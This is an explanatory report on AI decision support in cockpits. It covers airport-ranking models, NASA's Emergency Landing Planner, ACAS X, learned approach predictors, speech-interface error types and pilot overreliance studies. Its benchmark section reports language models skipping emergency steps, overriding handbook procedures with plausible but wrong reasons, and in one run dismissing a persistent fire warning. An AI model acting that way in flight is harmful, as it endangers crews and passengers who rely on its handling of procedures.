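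| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Airport A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Airport B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Airport C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

Airport A, for instance, scores 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.71. B leads narrowly. If the designers move 0.1 of weight from runway margin to time, A leads with 0.75, against 0.70 for B and 0.62 for C. Moving about 0.03 is enough to put A ahead.

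Either set of weights can be right, because how much runway margin is worth giving up to save a few minutes depends on the emergency. Time matters more when a passenger is seriously ill, and runway margin matters more when the brakes are failing. The diversion prototype that Zhang and colleagues built therefore loads different criteria for each type of emergency and lets pilots edit them. A pilot who sees only "1. Airport B" cannot tell that the ranking depends on someone else's judgement about this trade-off.

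Now suppose rain has soaked the runway at A. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) uses a rough rule that an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed at touchdown, though a real crew would use the performance data for its aircraft. At 140 knots with a 10-knot headwind, the rule gives 5,200 feet. Poor braking can double that to 10,400 feet. A 7,000-foot runway at A would be ample when dry but far too short in the worst wet case. The assistant therefore has to exclude A, which leaves B ahead of C under either set of weights.

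Limits such as whether the aircraft can stop on the runway have to be applied before the scoring, because in a weighted sum a short flight can make up for failing them. Even with a runway score of zero, A would total 0.65 under the weights that favour time and rank above C.

Missing data can also determine the ranking. Suppose the assistant has no data on ground services at B. If it enters zero, B's score falls to 0.65 and it comes last. If it enters a neutral 0.5, B scores 0.70 and A ranks first by 0.01. If it drops the criterion for all three airports, A ranks first again. Each treatment is defensible, and each moves B out of first place because data is missing.

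The totals also don't show uncertainty. If showers are moving towards B and its weather score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, its total could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.77, which is enough to rank it first or last. Showing 0.73 suggests more precision than the forecast supports. It would be more useful to show that B is best unless the showers arrive, because the crew could then watch the showers.

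### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

According to *A fuzzy-based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft*, most methods rank airfields by the features of the airfield alone, as the invented assistant does. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner also scores the route. Meuleau and colleagues designed it for aircraft with structural damage, whose pilots can no longer rely on their sense of how the aircraft will respond. It measures risk as expected loss of life, which puts the risks to people on board and on the ground on the same scale.

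The original risk model treats each nautical mile and each turn as a chance to lose control. The probability of keeping control over *d* nautical miles is (s × 0.99 × 0.9ʷ)ᵈ, where *s* is the probability of keeping control over one mile given the damage, 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse, and *w* is the severity of the weather from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), or 0 if there is none. Each turn multiplies the result by another probability below one. Long routes, bad weather and many turns therefore lower the score.

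Low cloud and poor visibility on the approach reduce the probability of success. The visibility factor, for example, falls from 1 at three miles to 0 at half a mile. The planner multiplies the probability of failure by the sum of the number of people on board and the number who live in a tenth of a square mile under the approach path. A densely populated area therefore matters little unless the aircraft is hard to control or the weather is bad.

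Runway length, width, crosswind and landing speed give a probability *p* of landing successfully. A runway that is too short lowers *p* but doesn't rule the airport out, so the 7,000-foot runway at Airport A would get 7,000/10,400, or about 0.67, for length. The expected loss in the landing is n × (1 − p²⁻ᶠ), where *n* is the number on board and *f* rates the emergency facilities from 0 to 1. With 150 people and *p* = 0.9, this gives 15 expected deaths at an airport with good facilities and 28.5 at one with none. If *p* is 1, facilities make no difference. That is reasonable for a damaged aircraft, but it also means that a nearby hospital would not lower the expected loss when the aircraft is sound and a passenger is ill.

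These probabilities cannot be true. At 0.99 per mile, even an otherwise undamaged aircraft in clear weather would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing a 100-mile flight. Ten miles of light weather would also reduce the chance to about a third. Meuleau and colleagues say they want only a rough ranking and do not intend to show the numbers to pilots. This is a sensible use of the model, though the penalties can still distort a ranking if they exaggerate some dangers more than others.

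To find routes, the team first divided the airspace into cells a mile square and 1,000 feet high and searched them with A*. This algorithm extends the most promising partial route first, judging each by its penalty so far plus an estimate of the penalty for the rest of the route. The search was slow because there were two to three million cells, and the grid produced zigzags that counted as risky turns. The 2009 version instead draws straight lines between the corners of storms and other obstacles. Along each line, it tracks the range of altitudes the aircraft can reach. For example, an aircraft at 20,000 feet that must descend by 100 to 300 feet per mile will be between 14,000 and 18,000 feet after 20 miles. The planner keeps only the routes that avoid obstacles within that range.

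By the 2010 experiment, the planner instead scattered 1,000 points through the airspace and connected each to its 100 nearest neighbours. It searched this network with the A* algorithm, then smoothed the result with a second search. It produced the whole list in less than six seconds. Either method can miss the best route because it searches only a sample of the possible routes.

In early tests without pilots, the planner routed an aircraft over Arizona around a line of thunderstorms to Flagstaff. When the team reduced the aircraft's range so that it could reach Flagstaff only by flying through the storms, the planner ranked Winslow first instead. These tests show that the ranking responds sensibly to its inputs, but they don't show whether it helps pilots.

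The 2010 experiment tested that with five airline crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew 16 combinations of damage, weather, location and pilot aid. The simplest aid listed nearby airports by runway length. The second ranked runways with the risk model but ignored weather along the way and drew no route. The third was the full planner. In mild weather the planner didn't measurably improve results, since a large airport with a long runway was usually nearby and easy to find. In poor weather crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few of the hardest cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid and four to five minutes with the planner.

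There is also some evidence that the planner ranked the options well. Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and almost all of them crashed. Crews that took the top option, a 7,000-foot runway with a strong headwind, were generally successful. But Meuleau and colleagues also found that the planner's model gave too little weight to crosswinds when the rudder was damaged and to high touchdown speeds, which can burst tyres. It also ignored rough terrain near the approach path.

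Five crews are too few for firm conclusions, and the pilots became familiar with the airports and types of damage during the study. The planner also needed the exact range of speeds and bank angles at which the damaged aircraft could still fly. Experimenters can supply these limits in a simulator, but they may be unknown after real damage.

All of this also assumes that minimising expected deaths is the right goal. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a search-based planner that minimises disruption to other air traffic while accounting for risk on the ground. Two planners with the same map and aircraft could thus recommend different airports without either making an error. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner also ranks diversion airports.

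### ACAS X and its precomputed answers

Collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision, when even a few seconds matter. The designers of ACAS X therefore had a computer work out the responses in advance, so the system on board only has to look them up.

TCAS uses rules to choose a manoeuvre. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough. Many further rules deal with exceptions, so it is difficult to predict the effect of changing any one of them.

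ACAS X replaces the rules with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. In the version for airliners, five quantities define a state: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Reducing the horizontal situation to one number keeps the problem small enough to solve. The actions are vertical advisories such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

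A transition model gives the probability of each next state. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and a range of delays before the pilot responds. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They assign small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The computer starts at the moment of potential collision, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards one time step at a time. For each state *s* and action *a* it calculates

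Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 5. If doing nothing carries a 2 per cent risk of collision and climbing carries a 0.1 per cent risk, doing nothing costs 20 and climbing costs 5 + 1 = 6, so the system advises a climb. If the risk of doing nothing is only 0.3 per cent, doing nothing costs 3, so the system issues no advisory.

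*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the calculation covers up to ten million states but takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table takes up about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the situation once per second. Because the exact state is always uncertain, the system looks up the cost of each action in every possible state, averages those costs weighted by the probability of each state, and selects the action with the lowest average. It can also add costs, for example to suppress advice to descend when the aircraft is already low.

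The optimisation produced some behaviour that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, it may be best to wait until it is clearer which will be higher. An early alert could send the pilot the wrong way and force a reversal.

In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS using recorded radar data, a statistical model of US airspace, specific procedures and deliberately difficult encounters. They measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, so the risk was almost 50 per cent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts overall.

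On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The designers had left these approaches out of the model because the aircraft fly close together on purpose and are rarely in danger, so the table was the best answer to a problem that did not include them. A designer who looked only at the overall alert rate would miss this increase.

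Katz and colleagues report that the team later flew 279 scripted encounters in two development campaigns, followed by a nine-month evaluation in normal operations, which led to further changes. These flights could show whether the simulations were realistic and whether pilots found the alerts acceptable, but there were far too few to measure the rate of near-collisions. The evidence for that rate still comes from simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, but in 2025 Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system.

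### A predictor that learns from past flights

The cockpit assistant from the SafeTeam project, a European research consortium, predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft close to landing is, for example, too fast or too high. Its only output is a text notice that the approach is likely to become unstable, so it has no options to rank. By EASA's definitions, this is probably human augmentation (1A). If the assistant also proposed extending the speed brakes or going around, it would be human assistance (1B).

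The assistant's notice comes from a model that the developers trained on recorded flight data, rather than from a rule they wrote by hand, according to SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025). The data come from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus, cover the Airbus A320, and include airspeed, pressure and engine performance. In the simulator, the assistant collects such data between ten and four miles before the runway.

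SafeTeam planned to choose the probability at which the notice appears with pilots, safety managers and human-factors specialists. The choice matters because unstable approaches are uncommon, so false warnings can outnumber correct ones. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 approaches are unstable, and the assistant catches 27 of them but also gives a false warning on 5 per cent of the stable ones. That makes about 48 false warnings, so nearly two in three notices would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce the false warnings but miss more of the unstable approaches.

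The developers built the assistant on a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich, and CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* records the plan to invite several crews to fly with it. Staff from the UK Civil Aviation Authority attended a demonstration and worked through test scenarios with the developers. SafeTeam's regulatory report places the technology in its "discovery phase" and gives no accuracy figures, leaving the results of the final exercises to a separate document. Pilots in the early focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it, so it is doubtful that the notice would add much. A warning might still be useful if it came before the pilots could see the problem, but this depends on the assistant's accuracy at six or eight miles out rather than in the last minute.

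### What a confidence score means

A learned model usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events with a score of *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. For example, if 100 approaches each have a score of 0.8 for becoming unstable, about 80 should become unstable. If only 50 do, the model is overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In the invented example, a model that gave every approach a score of 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but would never help a pilot. A model can also rank approaches correctly by risk while all its probabilities are wrong. The Emergency Landing Planner needs only the order, but an assistant that shows its confidence to pilots needs calibrated numbers, because pilots will use them to decide how far to trust it. Zhang and colleagues note that good calibration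 is often hard to achieve and that models can be wrong with high confidence.

Engineers check calibration on past cases, so the result holds for conditions like those in the data. SafeTeam's data came from particular airports and airlines, and its report warns that the data do not fully account for aircraft weight, weather and airport elevation. A model that relied on ground speed and had learned only from airports near sea level could label a normal approach as unstable at an airport 7,500 feet up. The air there is thinner, so an aircraft at the same indicated airspeed moves about 12 per cent faster over the ground than at sea level.

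A classifier can give a very confident score to an approach unlike any in its training data. Many classifiers calculate the score from how far a case lies from the boundary between stable and unstable approaches in that data. An unfamiliar case may lie far from the boundary and therefore get a score close to 0 or 1. The score does not include a separate measure of how familiar the case is.

An assistant must therefore also check whether the current flight falls within its operating domain, the range of conditions for which its developers have evidence. Some checks are simple, such as refusing to run on any aircraft other than an A320. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to detect. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that compares predicted flight states with their nearest neighbours in earlier data. The monitor also uses conformal prediction,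 which uses a model's past errors to set error margins that cover a chosen share of future cases. This guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so, like the confidence score, it becomes less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

An assistant with a strict domain check withholds its advice whenever conditions are unfamiliar. It will make fewer confident mistakes, but it will often be unavailable when a crew most needs help. Rare weather and unusual failures are the conditions most likely to fall outside the data, and NASA's crews gained most from their planner when the weather was bad.

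## How language models and speech interfaces perform in the cockpit

NASA's planner, ACAS X and SafeTeam's predictor each do one job, whereas a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate more of it, could in principle do many. It accepts instructions in ordinary words and can operate any system that engineers connect to it, so it is an obvious candidate for a virtual co-pilot such as Proxima. As with other learned models, researchers have to test it to find out how it behaves in an emergency.

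### A language model as pilot monitoring

For *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated cockpit in which a language model works as pilot monitoring. The captain, who is represented only by a written instruction at the start, flies the aircraft and chooses where to land. The model handles the systems, the switches, and the speed and power targets. Its four cockpit tools list the systems, read an instrument, set a control and end the run. Eight more tools look up information such as weather, aircraft performance and regulations.

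In an electrical fire on a Cessna, a successful run goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads the captain's instruction and queries the warning panel, which returns "ELECTRICAL FIRE".
2. It turns off the standby battery and main power, closes the cabin vents, shuts off heat and air, discharges the extinguisher and switches off the remaining electrical loads.
3. The simulator puts the fire out once all the necessary settings are in place. The model cannot declare the fire out itself.
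4. The model queries the panel again. If the warning has gone, it opens the vents to clear the smoke and restores power.
5. It ends the run.

Because the model operates the controls, it would be at least Level 2 under EASA's definitions. Level 2A would require that a pilot be able to veto the model's actions, but no pilot can do so in this test, and the model is instructed to act without asking the captain clarifying questions. The test therefore measures the model alone, not a team of pilot and AI.

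### How the benchmark defines success

Yuan and colleagues took the procedures from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They turned 12 emergency scenarios into 73 tasks by varying the starting conditions, and added 259 safety constraints. Some constraints forbid an action outright, such as shutting down the engine that still works. Others forbid an action in certain conditions, such as opening the vents during a fire, or require an action early on, such as setting the best glide speed after an engine failure. The simulator carries out a forbidden action without warning the model and records the violation, even if the model later reverses the action.

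A run counts as a safety-gated success only if the aircraft ends in the required state and the model breaks no constraint during the run. The success rate is the average over all tasks and runs. Pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. If a model tries three tasks three times each and succeeds every time on two tasks but never on the third, both measures are 67 per cent. If it succeeds twice on each task, the success rate is still 67 per cent, but pass^3 is zero.

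Twelve models made three runs per task, for a total of 2,628.

| Model | Safety-gated success | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks with three successes (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
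| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

A model can avoid most of the violations counted in the safety column by doing too little. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a constraint in one run out of 219, yet failed about 40 per cent of its runs. The pass^3 column is arguably the most relevant to a crew, because pilots need to know whether the assistant will manage an emergency every time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks.

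About 17 per cent of its attempts to set a control had no effect, for example because the control was already in that position. In a real cockpit, the captain would have to work out what each of these attempts was for.

### Steps left out

The 12 models failed 1,604 runs in total. In two thirds of these, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other parts of the procedure undone. In about a third, it missed a critical goal. Only 20 runs failed solely because the model broke a safety constraint.

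The repeated runs suggest that the models had learned the steps they left out. When GPT-5.6 Sol left out a step in a failed run, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 88 per cent of the time. The figure was above half for ten of the 12 models.

Yuan and colleagues also read all 557 failed runs of four models that return their reasoning as text. The most common pattern was inconsistent execution, which occurred in 54 per cent of the runs. The model skipped a step it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, with no visible reason. The cause is unclear, but the models may tend to stop once the instruments look normal, although their instructions included a warning that normal readings do not mean the procedure is complete.

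Human pilots forget steps too, which is why they use checklists. If forgetting is the main problem, ordinary checklist software that keeps a procedure open until every item is complete might help more than a better language model.

### Plausible reasons that conflict with the handbook

In 39 per cent of the 557 failed runs, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. In each case in the table below, at least three of the four models gave the same kind of reason. A cowl flap is a door that lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, and a governor regulates propeller speed.

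| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna: electrical fire still burning | Keep the vents closed until the fire is out | Opened the vents | To clear the smoke |
| Cessna: fire out, power needed | Restore heat, battery and avionics | Left some of them off | Isolation is safer after a fire |
| Cessna: high voltage or alternator failure | Switch off the first avionics circuit | Left it on | It is needed for radio and navigation |
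| Piper: engine fire | Open the cowl flap on the burning engine | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
| Piper: propeller turning too fast | Reduce power and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The governor must have failed |

These mistakes vary in seriousness. Leaving the cabin heating off after a fire is cautious, and few captains would object. Opening the vents can feed the fire, and shutting down a running engine makes a manageable problem worse. All of these count as failures in the success rate, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the failures were.

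In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro made several errors. It left the standby battery armed because the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", so the fire kept burning. The panel returned the fire warning on each of five further queries, but the model treated the warning as a leftover indication. It opened the vents, restored electrical power and ended the run with the aircraft still on fire. If a first officer dismissed a fire warning this way, a captain looking at the same panel might catch the error.

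Stronger models had less of an advantage on these errors than on others. The scenarios in the table account for 20 tasks. Across the 12 models, a ten-point increase in overall success went with an increase of about four points on these tasks and 12 points on the other 53. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on the 20 tasks and in 80 per cent on a comparison set that was equally hard for the weakest models. It put out the Cessna's engine fire in all six runs but completed the Piper's engine-fire procedure in only one of 12. General knowledge about fires seems to help except when a particular aircraft's handbook requires something different.

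### Limits of the test, and attempts to supply the manual

The models had to recall the procedures from training, without handbook text or a tool for retrieving a checklist, both of which a pilot would have. The test did not cover the captain's continuous control of the flight path, and nothing in the simulated aircraft changed until the model set a control, so a slow response had no consequences. No pilots worked with the models or attempted the same tasks, and without a human score it is hard to say how bad 72.6 per cent is. The results are also weak evidence of how models would perform in airliners, which have far more complex systems, and newer models may score higher.

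Written tests of aviation knowledge cannot replace this kind of test. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) put 300 multiple-choice questions to 44 models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 82.7 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for aviation professionals in a small, informal quiz. Half the questions concern airport ground operations, and Brooker and Hughes limit their proposal to uses that are not safety-critical. Yuan and colleagues compared knowledge with action directly by giving 1,200 questions to six of the models they tested. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same on the questions, but DeepSeek's success rate in the cockpit was more than twice Qwen's.

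Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) did supply the manual in *LeRAAT*, which connected GPT-4o, a much older model, to a simulated Airbus A320neo. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the software searches the aircraft's documents for the ten passages that best match the situation. It sends these to the model with the flight data, the warning messages, and the weather and runways at nearby airports. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can give advice but cannot move any switches.

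Three professional pilots flew two scenarios with the A320 tool, a suspected fuel leak in cruise and the loss of two hydraulic pumps on final approach. All three valued the comparison of nearby airports, and those who followed the advice resolved the situation faster. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there were only three pilots and the trial did not measure how often the advice was correct. The tool lacked notices of closed runways and similar restrictions, so it could recommend an airport that the crew could not use. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a somewhat larger trial of language-model guidance, with eight pilots in virtual reality.

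Retrieval would probably help most with the errors in the table above, because the retrieved page would contradict the model's reason. It might help less with skipped steps, since the models often carried out those steps in other runs. Testing this would require rerunning the 73 tasks with the handbook available.

### Three ways to misread a spoken message

All three pilots wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. Speech keeps the hands free, but it introduces errors before the model processes the request. EASA covers these errors in objectives HF-10 to HF-14 of Issue 02, for systems that use spoken natural language.

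The simplest type of error is a recognition error, where the system gets the words wrong. Under EASA's HF-10, the system must detect that the pilot is addressing it, identify what the pilot wants and acknowledge that request. EASA also wants the interface to be transparent enough for the pilot to spot a wrong interpretation easily.

EASA uses "misunderstanding" for cases where the listener doesn't get the full literal meaning, for instance because the radio cuts out. In a "misinterpretation", the listener wrongly fills in something the speaker left unsaid. For example, if a pilot says "set two five zero", this could mean a heading of 250 degrees, a speed of 250 knots or flight level 250. An assistant can transcribe every word correctly and still turn the aircraft when the pilot wanted it to slow down.

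Objectives HF-11 and HF-12 concern mistakes by the pilot. The system should detect from the pilot's replies and control inputs that the pilot may have missed or misread a message. EASA lists repeated requests and later corrections as signs of trouble. But pilots also repeat a request when the assistant has made a mistake. An assistant that takes repetition as proof of the pilot's confusion would then explain its earlier message instead of rechecking what the pilot asked for.

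Designers can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the language. EASA describes a procedural style, similar to radio phraseology, in which each message names the parameter and its value, as in "speed two five zero". The pilot then has the extra burden of remembering the permitted phrases, and fixed phrases don't solve the problem of a noisy cockpit or a stressed voice.

### A readback that exposes an error

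In an invented example, an assistant handles the radio on an airliner at flight level 310. The controller clears the flight to climb to flight level 350 after passing RIVER, a point 20 nautical miles ahead, because another aircraft will cross at flight level 330 before the airliner gets there.

Static covers the words "after passing RIVER". The assistant stores an instruction to climb to flight level 350 and reads it back with the call sign. The controller notices that the condition is missing, says "negative" and repeats the clearance. This time the assistant stores and reads back both the level and the condition. The controller hears no error, and the aircraft stays level until it passes RIVER. Without the correction, the aircraft, flying at eight miles a minute, would have started climbing two and a half minutes early, towards the path of the other aircraft.

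Static caused what EASA calls a misunderstanding, because the assistant missed part of the literal meaning. If the assistant had recognized all the words but treated the condition as optional, it would have misinterpreted the clearance.

For the readback to work, the assistant has to generate it from the values that will control the aircraft. If it repeats its transcript instead, the readback can be perfect even though the software that stores the clearance has dropped the condition. The aircraft must also wait to carry out the instruction until the controller has monitored the readback and corrected it if necessary. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a testbed for such assistants, gives this as the standard sequence for pilots. The controller also has to notice that something is missing, which is probably harder than noticing a wrong number.

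### Measured error rates

People make these mistakes too. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), on a large collection of air traffic recordings, cites research indicating that between one in 100 and one in 16 communications may contain an error. An assistant can therefore be useful without being perfect, but it must not add many errors of its own.

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In Airbus's 2018 challenge, the best of 22 teams reached 7.62 per cent, or about one error in 13 words (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018, *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge*). If errors were spread evenly, more than half of all ten-word messages would contain at least one. Pilots' speech was about twice as hard to transcribe as controllers' speech. Fine-tuning newer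 models on simulated and synthetic air traffic speech has since brought substantial improvements, according to *AIRHILT*.

A model with a low word error rate can still make dangerous mistakes, because a wrong digit in an altitude counts the same as a wrong "the". *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights errors by their consequences, using ratings from 40 air traffic controllers. Its score for an instruction is close to 10⁻⁵ᶠ, where *f* is the share of the total weight that the model got wrong. Sending a pilot to "Singapore tower" instead of "Singapore ground" gets 8 per cent of the weight wrong and scores 0.39, compared with 0.92 under an ordinary weighted average. Changing flight level 240 to 250 gets 32 per cent wrong and scores 0.02, compared with 0.68. The exponential score agreed better than the weighted average with the controllers' judgements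 of which outputs were acceptable.

Chang and colleagues used correct transcripts, so their results exclude speech recognition errors. Without special training or worked examples, GPT-5.4 identified every action and its required details in only 44 per cent of 500 instructions. The strict scoring counted some minor errors as failures, such as putting the right heading in the wrong part of the answer, but other failures left out a value or condition entirely.

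The team also asked models whether 1,000 written readbacks were correct. Six models without special training were right 71 to 79 per cent of the time. This is poor, because 700 of the readbacks contained an error, so rejecting every one would have scored 70 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small models to between 93 and 94.6 per cent. Missing conditions, such as the one in the RIVER example, remained harder for the models to detect than wrong values or call signs.

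Other readback checkers have produced similar figures, though on different data. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 91 per cent accuracy in classifying readbacks from a partly synthetic dataset. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* describes an earlier system that detected 81 per cent of readback errors in real recordings from Icelandic en-route airspace. Most real readbacks are correct, so false alarms could outnumber correctly detected errors, as with SafeTeam's warnings.

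An assistant could catch some errors by comparing the words of a clearance with the state of the aircraft. For example, an aircraft already at flight level 310 cannot climb to flight level 250. This check would miss the lost condition in the RIVER example, because the aircraft could physically have climbed at once. In *AviationLMM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise current speech systems for using only audio and propose a model that would combine audio with radar tracks and flight data, but they report no test results.

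### Repair and interruption

HF-13 requires the system to resolve a confirmed misunderstanding. EASA suggests repeating the message with emphasis on the misunderstood part, asking a question, adding context or moving the message to a display. HF-14 requires the system to take turns, stay silent while the pilot is talking to someone else, and recognise from tone and phrasing when a speaker has finished.

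The goals of correcting the pilot's mistakes and not interrupting can conflict. If the pilot sets the wrong altitude while talking to a controller, the assistant should correct the mistake but should not talk over the radio call. EASA allows the assistant to interrupt with a higher-priority message when nobody is dealing with an emergency. The designer still has to rank the messages, and a wrong altitude may be urgent or harmless depending on the traffic. Showing the correction on a display avoids the interruption, but the pilot may not look at it in time.

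None of the five objectives sets a maximum error rate. Another objective, HF-21, requires that pilots be able to turn speech off and use something else, and EASA does not accept a simple mute button. The system should also track how well it is interpreting the pilot and announce when it is about to suspend speech. Noise and stress degrade speech recognition, so during an emergency, when speech would keep both hands free, the pilot may have to switch to a screen or cursor.

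## How the form of advice changes a pilot's reasoning

An assistant can use information about an airport to recommend landing there, to point out that the runway is wet and leave the choice to the pilot, or to command a turn towards the airport. In experiments since the early 1990s, the form of the advice has affected which facts pilots examined and, in some cases, where they decided to fly.

### Forward and backward reasoning

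Pilots can reason forward, working from the facts to a choice as FOR-DEC prescribes, or backward, starting with a proposed answer and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. When a passenger has chest pains, a pilot reasoning forward would compare flight times, runways and hospitals before choosing an airport. If an assistant has put the nearest airport at the top of a list, the pilot may only check that its runway is long enough.

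Checking a good proposal can be quicker than working out a plan from scratch, but pilots tend to check only what is on the screen. For example, if the nearest town's hospital cannot treat heart attacks and the assistant has no data on hospitals, nothing in the proposal prompts the pilot to ask what the hospital can treat.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that most decision aids push people into backward reasoning because they immediately recommend an end result, such as an airport. Their alternative is continuous support, in which the assistant gives hints about constraints throughout the flight and never names a best choice. The idea came from a 2023 study of diversions in which unobtrusive hints looked promising, though it remained unclear whether they would work better than recommendations.

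### Four versions of a diversion assistant

The 2024 experiment compared the two directly. Zhang and colleagues built four versions of their tablet assistant. All four had a map and a table with the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each airport.

- With recommendations, pilots opened the assistant when an emergency occurred. It ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
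- With continuous support, pilots could also see the table in normal flight, with highlights for general problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency the highlights adapted to its type, so a crosswind might turn red after an engine failure. The assistant never ranked the airports.
- The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline had the map and table, without highlights or ranking, and only in an emergency.

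Eight professional pilots used each version, and each pilot flew three scenarios alone in an A320 simulator while thinking aloud. The pilots came from four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours, but only two of the 32 were captains. The ranking came from a hand-tuned score rather than a trained model, which matters little here because the experiment studied how pilots respond to advice.

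In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice meant to build trust, and 30 pilots went there. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. The team expected pilots to resist this, because four others had said beforehand that they would rather stay within Europe. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight with no AI support. The scenario therefore couldn't show how pilots treat a recommendation they dislike.

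### Hamburg closes

Results did differ between the versions in the third scenario. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed Hamburg, the destination. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. However, every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover had filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based. The assistant had no traffic data, and the team had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what the table showed.

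Pilots who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was running out of space. Overreliance generally means following advice that one should reject, and Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. In the table, the relative risk is the share of pilots who were overreliant divided by the share in the baseline group.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Relative risk (95% interval) | One-sided p-value | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
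|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – | – | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39) | 0.02 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28) | 0.14 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23) | 0.28 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations alone led to more overreliance than the baseline, but the difference was only just statistically significant. If one fewer pilot in that group had chosen Hanover, the p-value would have been 0.06. A standard correction for three comparisons would also raise it to about 0.06. The sixfold estimate is very rough, because its interval runs from a slight reduction in risk to a 39-fold increase.

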